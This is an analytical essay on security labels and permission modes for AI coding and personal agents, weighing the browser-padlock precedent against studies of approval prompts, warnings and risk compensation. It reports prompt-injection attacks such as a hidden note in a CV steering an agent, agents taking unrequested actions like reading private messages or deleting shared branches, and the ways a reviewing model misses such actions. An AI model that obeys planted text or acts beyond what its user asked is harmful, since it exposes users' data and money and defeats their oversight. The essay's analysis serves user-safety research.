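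Unlike Lockdown Mode, auto mode depends on a model's judgement, and Anthropic warns that it "does not guarantee safety". If a user tells the agent not to publish anything yet, the second model treats this as a reason to block publishing. But it rereads the conversation each time, so the instruction can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation. Anthropic advises people who want a firm guarantee to write a blocking rule, which applies in every mode.

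The unsupervised modes come with warnings. The first time someone starts Claude Code with bypass mode enabled, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility for whatever the agent does without checks. The program closes if they decline. Once they accept, later sessions skip the dialog, leaving only the words in the status bar. Visual Studio Code also displays a warning when someone first chooses Bypass Approvals or Autopilot. Frequent approval prompts at the default level help explain why people choose these modes anyway. When Visual Studio Magazine (2026) tried that level, the agent stopped for approval nine times in one early test and 13 times in another. Companies can forbid the modes that skip prompts, using a control that GitHub announced in *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026).

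Some makers describe these modes bluntly. *Permission modes*, from the data company Snowflake, tells users that the company's agent can still make destructive changes when approvals are bypassed, and "you just won't be asked first". Salesforce's term "safety guardrails" needs more explanation. According to its *Permissions and Safety*, the guardrails have no effect in two modes, in one because the agent asks about every action and in the other because every action runs. Users therefore have to know which mode is on to know whether the guardrails do anything.

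### What a sandbox label leaves out

The 2025 paper *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* found that many products show users that an agent is working in a sandbox, but not whether the sandbox is working properly, for example whether anything has leaked from it. It recommended showing this too, but warned that a poor measure could make people think a faulty sandbox was sound.

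A sandbox that works as designed may still allow more than people expect. According to Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code*, the Copilot sandbox allows outgoing network connections by default, and users can run a command to see which restrictions are in force. A sandbox can protect the rest of the computer from an agent's mistakes and still let the agent send out anything it can read.

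### Verified connectors and plugins

Agents also use add-ons from other companies, such as connectors that link Claude to a calendar or a customer database. In Anthropic's directory, a connector gets a checkmark if Anthropic has verified it and the word "Community" if it has only passed automated checks. Anthropic also gives an "Anthropic Verified" badge to some plugins, which bundle several tools, after an additional review of their quality and safety.

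The marks indicate that an add-on has been reviewed, but they don't restrict it. Anthropic tells users that a connector's label doesn't change what the connector can do, that its developer can change its tools at any time, and that Anthropic doesn't control how an outside company handles their data. Its directory policy provides for both initial and ongoing reviews, which helps, but a developer could still change a tool between reviews. Certificate authorities had a similar problem with websites.

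An agent may also choose software itself, in which case a mark would have to influence the agent rather than the user. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) tested whether coding assistants would take steps to verify software packages that carried a trust signal. The assistants took such steps in 8 of 1,344 trials with a signal and in none of 384 trials without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

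### Experiments with labels and warnings

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a test of a browser-style indicator on agents. Its 303 participants each used an agent for three tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering emails. Every task contained an attack, such as a hidden note in a CV that made the agent favour that candidate.

One group saw a general warning at the start. A second saw a small icon and a warning with every answer. The researchers cited the browser padlock as a precedent for this design, although the icon signalled risk rather than safety. A third group got an alert that interrupted them when the agent produced something suspicious. People reported noticing something unusual in 8.6% of tasks with the opening warning, 20.0% with the icon and 25.0% with the alert. The paper describes these as shares of participants, but its other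 figures fit only if they are shares of tasks. Few people could say what was wrong, and with the opening warning the share of correct descriptions was 2.7%.

The order matches browser research, in which interruptions worked better than passive signs, but the comparison has weaknesses. According to the paper, people were randomly divided into groups of about 100, yet its results come from groups of 183, 60 and 60, so it is unclear whether the warnings were assigned entirely at random. Every task included an attack, so the study couldn't measure false alarms. An alert may have helped people recognise an attack, or just made them more likely to say that something seemed odd.

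The alert helped most when people could easily check the agent's work. When the task was writing a cover letter, 6.3% of people noticed something with the opening warning and 40% did with the alert. When it was planning a trip, where checking would have meant comparing prices and routes, the figures were 7.9% and 15%.

Some people who missed the attack trusted agents more afterwards, especially if they had seen the icon or the alert. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". A warning can also reassure people who take it as a sign that somebody is looking after them. But the study can't show how often this happened, because every group saw some kind of warning, and finishing a task with a helpful agent could increase trust by itself.

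Experiments on chatbots, which only answer questions, have found that labels have modest effects. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a preregistered study of 2,610 people who used a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Labels that warned about the flattery lowered several measures of trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. The researchers had chosen 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The warnings had limited effect on how much the chatbot's advice influenced people. A label that only identified the chatbot as AI made no measurable difference.

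In *Safety Nudges* (2026), people who saw warnings while using a chatbot examined individual answers more carefully, but their overall trust in chatbots hardly changed. In a follow-up, 13 people described the warning tool as a reminder, a check, a safety net or a source of reassurance. That count combines all four descriptions, so it doesn't show how many people felt reassured.

The evidence on reassuring labels is older and mixed. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews some studies in which seals increased trust in online shops and others in which labels, including certification labels for AI, had no effect on trust. None of these experiments tested whether labeling an agent with a word such as "protected" led people to give it more to do or check its work less.

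### Experiments with approval prompts

Researchers know more about approval prompts, which, unlike labels, stop the agent until the user answers. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most prompts in commercial agents show a raw command on a single line, which people without technical knowledge typically can't judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about how agents handle files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which users had approved everything in advance and 31 in which the prompt was uninformative.

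Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result, reported the largest experiment in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In it, 1,053 paid testers did coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked the same command in 937 cases (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

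The testers had less to lose than people working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual, like the role-players in the 2007 bank experiment. Testers who saw more than 50 prompts may also have differed from the rest, for instance by approving things faster from the start. The comparison covered only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how often auto mode blocks safe ones. Still, these limitations couldn't easily account for the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%.

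Anthropic also reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate isn't strong evidence that users are careless. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, so differences in who used each mode, and for what work, could explain part of the gap.

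People without a software background may do better, at least over a short session. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused each action. In the second group, an AI model allowed harmless actions and referred the rest, including all seven unrequested ones, to the user. The third group set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

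| | Approve every action | Automated review first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved, when the agent asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions the agent asked about. They may have felt their rules had already dealt with the real dangers, but the experiment can't confirm this. Late in the study, Yan recruited extra participants for this group alone, so assignment was not fully random. Of this group's differences from the first and second groups, only the first remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

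Nearly everyone approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, but many travellers would welcome such a call. That explanation is less convincing for the 17 of 23 people in the third group who let the agent read private messages when it asked. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, although the groups differed considerably in how much they blocked. Asking people whether they feel in control is therefore a poor test of whether a permission system protects them.

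In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) used 18 interviews and a survey to ask software practitioners about their habits. Of the 107 people who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved them by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, and the true share who have become less careful is probably higher.

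Of the same 107 people surveyed, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and three of the interviewees said they paid less attention there. This is reasonable if a sandbox guards against the danger they have in mind, but riskier if they are worried about leaked data and haven't checked whether it restricts network access.

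## Whether the browser precedent applies to "protected" badges on AI agents

Nobody appears to have tested whether a "protected" badge leads people to give an AI agent more work or to check its work less. The case against such badges therefore rests mostly on an analogy with browsers. Google dropped Chrome's padlock because the icon certified only an encrypted connection, many people thought it meant more than that, and nearly every site had one, including dishonest sites. Google could drop it because Chrome still encrypted connections and could detect and mark those that weren't encrypted. The table shows how well each step of this argument applies to agents.

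| Step in the argument | Browsers | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| The sign certifies something narrow | True | True of modes whose makers publish their limits |
| People read more into it | Measured, though estimates vary widely | Inferred from browsers and from studies of other labels |
| The sign also appears in bad cases | Measured: about 95% of phishing pages use HTTPS | Follows from how modes work |
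| Software can recognise the bad state | Always, for HTTP | Reliably for permissions, less so for harmful actions |
| The good state is normal | True of the great majority of page loads | Doubtful |
| The protection continues without the sign | True | True if the mode stays on |

### A narrow guarantee and a broad word

Lockdown Mode can stop ChatGPT from sending someone's tax records to a stranger's website, but planted text can still make its summary of those records wrong. A user who sees only the word "protected" can't tell this, because the word doesn't specify a danger. Many people assumed the padlock covered whatever they were worried about, so users will probably assume the same of "protected".

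A "protected" badge would also stay on while an agent followed planted instructions, because the mode would still be on, just as a padlock appears on a phishing page because the connection is encrypted. The badge therefore can't help a user tell whether a task went well or badly.

Most people judge a site by its familiarity and appearance. In the login-page survey by Thompson and colleagues, Americans who felt comfortable most often said it was because they knew the site. One participant in the 2021 padlock survey by von Zezschwitz and colleagues wrote that the shop "looks professional enough to have adequate security".

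People seem to judge agents in much the same way. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, people noticed something wrong in 24.3% of tasks where the agent's output didn't match what they expected, and in 6.9% of tasks where it did. The cause could run either way, since someone who has spotted an attack will naturally call the output inconsistent. But one participant described checking "the first few things" and trusting the agent after that. Knowing a task was risky didn't help much. Participants rated a medical task the most dangerous of the nine, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed something wrong only 7.3% of the time.

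Familiar content may be an even less reliable sign of safety with agents than with websites. A phishing site has to imitate a site the victim trusts, whereas an agent manipulated by planted text is still the user's own agent, with its usual tone and layout. Li and colleagues also point out that people may be wary of an unexpected email but tend to trust an agent they have just given a task.

### HTTP is easier to detect than a harmful action

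A browser can recognise without judgement that a page arrived over HTTP, but whether an agent's action is harmful often depends on what the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program's code). The agent deletes branches from a shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer, but if they meant the server, the same command would have been correct.

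In early tests of auto mode, the model that reviews actions let through 17% of 52 real actions that went further than Anthropic's employees wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. The browser's "Not secure" label is always right about the connection, but a label that appeared only on "dangerous" actions would be missing whenever the software made this mistake.

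Permissions are easier to label, because software can usually determine whether an agent may reach the internet, spend money or send email without asking. Permission labels could be nearly as reliable as the browser's "Not secure" label. Like that label, they would describe a condition that makes harm possible, without predicting harm.

Even so, an accurate description of a permission can mislead. Anthropic reported that in June 2026, 5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version allowed it to run any command. Another 43% had rules that allowed nearly as much, such as permission to run any program written in Python. "May run Python" sounds limited, but a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. A useful label has to describe what the agent could do with a permission, which takes more thought than detecting HTTP.

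### Is ordinary agent use safe enough to leave unmarked?

Chrome removed its reassuring signs only after encrypted pages had become normal. If agent makers removed their "protected" badges today, users would have to assume that an agent without any label was reasonably safe. When OpenAI introduced its "Elevated Risk" labels in February 2026, it wrote that some network-related features carried risks that "aren't yet fully addressed" by the industry's safeguards.

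Agents have improved since then, but not all to the same degree. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test coding agents available in July against 72 attacks using planted text, each tried ten times. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attempts succeeded in Codex's comparable mode and 19.03% with full access. Anthropic had an interest in the result, and OpenAI updated its mode before Anthropic published the result. Even for the Claude models, the true share of attacks that work could be as high as about 4% if the 72 were a random sample of possible attacks, and a determined attacker would design new ones for the specific model.

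HTTPS provides much the same guarantee in every browser, so people lose little when a browser stops showing an indicator for it. The protection in an AI agent's ordinary mode, however, can differ considerably between products. In this respect, agents today are more like the web of 2015 than the web of 2023. Marking every risky use might not work yet either, because if most uses are risky, the warning would be too common to stand out, as "Not secure" would have been before HTTPS became common.

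### Keeping the protection without the badge

Browser makers removed a security indicator but kept the encryption, and extended it by trying HTTPS first on every site. The precedent is therefore no argument against sandboxes, blocking rules or Lockdown Mode. If anything, it is a reason to turn such protection on by default so that users don't have to look for it. Anthropic began doing this with auto mode in August 2026.

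There is still a good case for displaying the mode. A browser encrypts connections automatically, and its user ordinarily has nothing to decide. An agent's mode changes what the agent can do, and the user often chooses it. In the terminal version of Claude Code, pressing Shift+Tab switches modes, so a user can easily end up in the wrong one. A programmer who wrongly believes that the agent will ask before deleting anything may give it a vague instruction and leave it unattended. Removing the mode display because browsers removed the padlock would make this mistake more likely.

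A badge may also encourage people to use a safer mode, which they need some encouragement to do because safer modes limit features or take more time. Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks. It also found that 62% of users had either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about certain commands. A company that accepts the limits of a stricter mode might want a badge that shows this to its clients. Browser labels appear to have influenced site owners in a similar way, but nobody has tested whether badges on agents would have this effect.

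The reward works only if people value the badge, and then products with weaker protection have a reason to display one too. A badge can also stay in place after the work behind it has declined. *Verified, not generated* (2026) studied university students who used AI-written study materials that a tutor had checked. The students relied on the "verified" label instead of checking the materials themselves, which was reasonable because they knew the tutor, who had done the checking. But the checking could become cursory without any change to the label, for instance if the university produced more material than the tutor had time to read. The paper recommends recording what was checked, by whom and when. An agent's maker could attach a similar record to a "protected" badge, with the date of the last security test and the version it covered, though few users would open it.

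### What people infer when there is no warning

If positive badges reassure too much, makers of AI agents could use only negative labels such as "Elevated Risk". But people may then conclude that everything without a label is safe, as some study participants did with Internet Explorer's phishing filter.

In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 24 news headlines, half of them false, to each of 5,271 Americans. One group saw no warnings, and the other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the 12 false headlines. The warnings made people slightly less likely to believe the headlines that carried them, but made all the other headlines seem somewhat more accurate, including the six false ones without a warning.

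As with the phishing filter, trusting a headline more because it has no warning is reasonable up to a point, since somebody may have checked it and found it true. But it misleads readers who overestimate how many headlines the fact-checkers have examined.

In a second experiment, which measured 1,568 people's willingness to share headlines, Pennycook and colleagues also marked some true headlines "TRUE". The effect on unmarked headlines disappeared and even reversed slightly, because people could now see that unmarked headlines had not been checked. This supports some positive labels, provided that each is attached to a particular item that somebody has examined, but a "protected" badge on a whole agent does not meet that condition.

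Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, found something similar with images. They asked 1,354 people to judge news posts, some with labels identifying AI-made pictures. The labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI-made pictures, but more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made pictures. They also made people less likely to believe true claims with a labelled picture. Participants used the label to judge whether the claim was true, although it indicated only that AI had made the picture.

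OpenAI puts its "Elevated Risk" label on what it calls "a short list" of features. Users could easily assume that OpenAI has examined every other feature and found it safe. Explaining the policy may not prevent this. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), summarising earlier research, reports that the effect on unlabelled items persists after such an explanation.

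These experiments used headlines and pictures, so applying them to agents is again an inference, and there is some evidence against it. In the follow-up to *Safety Nudges*, 27 of 45 people said they had become more cautious or less trusting in chats where the warning tool was not active. They seem to have applied what they learned from the warnings to unmarked answers. In the padlock survey, only 6% of participants mentioned the absence of a warning as a reason to trust the shop, but people may rely on a missing warning without thinking to mention it.

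### When protection leads people to take more risk

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risk because one feels protected. For example, people who wear seat belts may drive faster. People who use agents could compensate by delegating more tasks, delegating riskier ones or checking less. Suppose an agent causes two harms per 1,000 tasks, and a safe mode halves that rate. The table shows how each kind of compensation could cancel the improvement.

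| | Tasks | Harms per 1,000 tasks | Total harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe mode | 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Safe mode, same behaviour | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Safe mode, twice as many equally risky tasks | 2,000 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe mode, plus 250 tasks that are four times as risky | 1,250 | 1 for the old tasks, 4 for the new | 2 |
| Safe mode, and the user stops checking | 1,000 | 2 | 2 |

The last row shows the result if the user used to catch half of the agent's harmful mistakes before they did damage, but no longer checks. The mode's improvement disappears, even though the user delegates no new tasks.

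The more harm a protected mode prevents, the more extra risk people would have to take to cancel the gain. If it prevents 90% of harms, they would have to delegate ten times as many equally risky tasks. Even then they may be better off, because they get more done for the same amount of harm, just as a driver may reasonably go faster in a car with better brakes. A vague badge is more worrying because it could encourage people to take risks that the mode does nothing to reduce. Someone who sees "protected" on an agent that can't alter files outside one folder might let it answer her email, which the restriction doesn't make any safer.

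No browser study appears to have measured both whether a security indicator leads people to take more risks and whether those risks lead to more harm. Chrome's 2019 experiment included only genuine sites. The simulated phishing attack by Ma and colleagues came closest, but it was too small to give a clear result.

Studies of antivirus software have looked for risk compensation more directly. Pearman, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Compensation in Home-User Computer Security Behavior*, observed more than 200 Windows users for over a year and surveyed 249 people. Users with antivirus software were more likely to have switched off system updates and to report putting off other updates, but neither difference was statistically significant. They were significantly more likely to have had a virus in the past, which might be why they had installed the software. One participant described something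 close to compensation, writing "I like to poke around on the Internet" and explaining that they needed something to clean up afterwards.

Jardine (2020) surveyed 1,072 people and found that users of commercial antivirus software were more likely to report a security incident in the past year. The difference remained after accounting for the possibility that incidents had led people to buy the software. But the software may have alerted its users to incidents that other people never noticed, so this is only suggestive evidence that antivirus users took more risks.

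Anthropic reports that business customers' staff who use its AI agent's auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). In its comparison of flagged sessions, unrequested serious harm was 2.6 times as common with manual approval as in auto mode. If that ratio held for all work, people using auto mode would have to delegate 2.6 times as much before total harm returned to its level under manual approval. With 25% more work, total harm would still be less than half that level. This calculation is rough because users chose their own modes and pull requests are not the same as tasks.

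People may also have fewer chances to notice a problem. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. Auto mode is meant to do this, but someone who used to look at the screen every few minutes, if only to click "approve", might now look once an hour.

It isn't clear how much difference a badge would make. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) studied people who could either use an AI assistant or do a task themselves. They did not avoid the assistant for more destructive operations, and used it slightly more for deleting things than for updating them. The paper suggests, as a hypothesis, that reliance on an assistant is mostly a stable personal habit, in which case a badge may change little. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 students, found instead that trust depended on whether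 an action could be undone and whether other people would see it. The students also wanted to set the agent's freedom separately for each type of action. Such users might respond to a label, especially one about a particular action.

### Comparing three labels

The labels below could all appear on the same agent at different times. They differ in how much a user can correctly infer from them.

| Label | What a user can correctly infer | What a user may wrongly infer |
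|---|---|---|
| "Protected" | That the maker has turned on some safeguard | That the agent can't be tricked, lose files, leak data or give bad advice |
| "Network access off" | That the agent can't fetch web pages or send data to outside sites | That planted text in a local file can't mislead it, or that it can't delete anything |
| "This agent can send email without asking" | That a message could go out before the user sees it | That the agent asks before doing anything else |

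"Protected" is the only one of these labels that nobody could prove false in ordinary use. If an agent deletes a folder, its maker can reply that the protection was against something else. A tester can check "Network access off", which is false if the agent reaches an outside site. That label can still be slightly inaccurate, because many agents run on a model in their maker's data centre, so the conversation travels over a network even when the agent can't open a web page. For those agents, "This agent can't contact other websites" would be more accurate, and easier for people who don't know what network access involves.

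The email label is negative, but it gives users something to act on. They can turn the permission off, look in the sent folder, or avoid giving the agent confidential material. It also concerns the kind of action that mattered most to the students in *Assistant or Actor?*, because an email is visible to others and hard to take back. Its main weakness is the one Pennycook and colleagues found with headlines. If the agent can also make payments without asking, a label that mentions only email is misleading, because users may take it as the full list. A short, complete list of what the agent can do without asking would be better.

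The closest experiment on wording gives weak support for specific labels. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, only the labels that described the chatbot's tendency to flatter had a measurable effect. They made people slightly less inclined to use the chatbot again, by 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations, but didn't reduce people's feeling that it understood and cared about them, and hardly changed its influence. A precise label may therefore improve what people know about an agent without much changing how they use it.

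### An experiment modelled on Chrome's

An agent maker could settle much of this by hiding the badge from a random group of users and leaving everything else unchanged, as Chrome did. Everyone would have the same safe mode on by default, because people who had turned it on themselves would know about it without a badge. One group would see "Protected", another would see no badge, and a third could see a specific label such as "Network access off". Everyone would still get a warning if they switched the mode off. Any difference between the groups would then come from the label rather than the protection.

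Chrome's experiment ran for two weeks, which is probably too short for a test of badges on agents. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and that people give it more freedom as they gain experience. A badge might speed up this change without a visible effect in the first two weeks, so the experiment should run for several months.

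The researchers would need to measure three things:

- **Delegation:** how many tasks each person gives the agent, how many of those are hard to undo, and which accounts the person connects to it.
- **Checking:** how often people open the agent's work, correct it or refuse a request. The researchers could also stage a harmless test like Anthropic's, with a fake dangerous command.
- **Harm:** how often the agent deletes, sends, buys or reveals something against the user's wishes.

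Harm is the most important outcome and the hardest to measure. The researchers couldn't rely on complaints, because people who check less also notice fewer harms, so a badge that made users careless could appear to make them safer. Software would have to search all the tasks for possible harms, and reviewers who didn't know which group a user was in would have to judge the results. Even good software would produce many false alarms. If one task in 1,000 caused harm and the software wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless tasks, there would be about four false alarms for every real harm. Auto mode blocked harmless actions at that 0.4% rate in Anthropic's early tests.

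Rare harms also require a very large experiment. Suppose that the agent causes 1.0 harms per 1,000 tasks without the badge, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 1.2 with it. The usual formula for the number of tasks in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.001 and p₂ is 0.0012, the rates of harm without and with the badge. The figure 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% if the badge has no effect, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. Each group would need about 430,000 tasks, with about 430 harms expected without the badge and 516 with it. Detecting a smaller rise, from 1.0 to 1.1 harms per 1,000 tasks, would take about 1.6 million tasks per group.

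The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, but one person's tasks tend to resemble each other. If each person contributed 50 tasks with a correlation of 0.01 between them, each group would need about 49% more tasks, or roughly 640,000 from 13,000 people. A product with 1.3 million active users could supply them by putting 1% of its users in each group.

Comparing harms per task would also miss one of the main effects, a change in how many tasks people delegate. If the badge led people to delegate 20% more tasks of the same kind, the rate would stay at 1.0 harms per 1,000 tasks, but each person would suffer 20% more harm on average. The researchers should therefore also count harms per person and weigh them against the extra work people got done.

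The staged test of checking would be much cheaper. In Anthropic's experiment, 13.6% of testers refused the dangerous command, and by the same formula, detecting a fall to 10% would take about 1,260 people per group. A smaller company could afford this. If the badge clearly made people less likely to refuse, the company would have reason to change it without waiting for hundreds of real harms.

The experiment would be easiest to justify in a product that already displays a badge, because hiding "Protected" while keeping the mode on would probably do no more than make people more cautious. A product without a badge would have to add one, and if it caused false reassurance, any harm would fall on the people who saw it. The product's maker should start with a small group and be ready to stop, as Google was.
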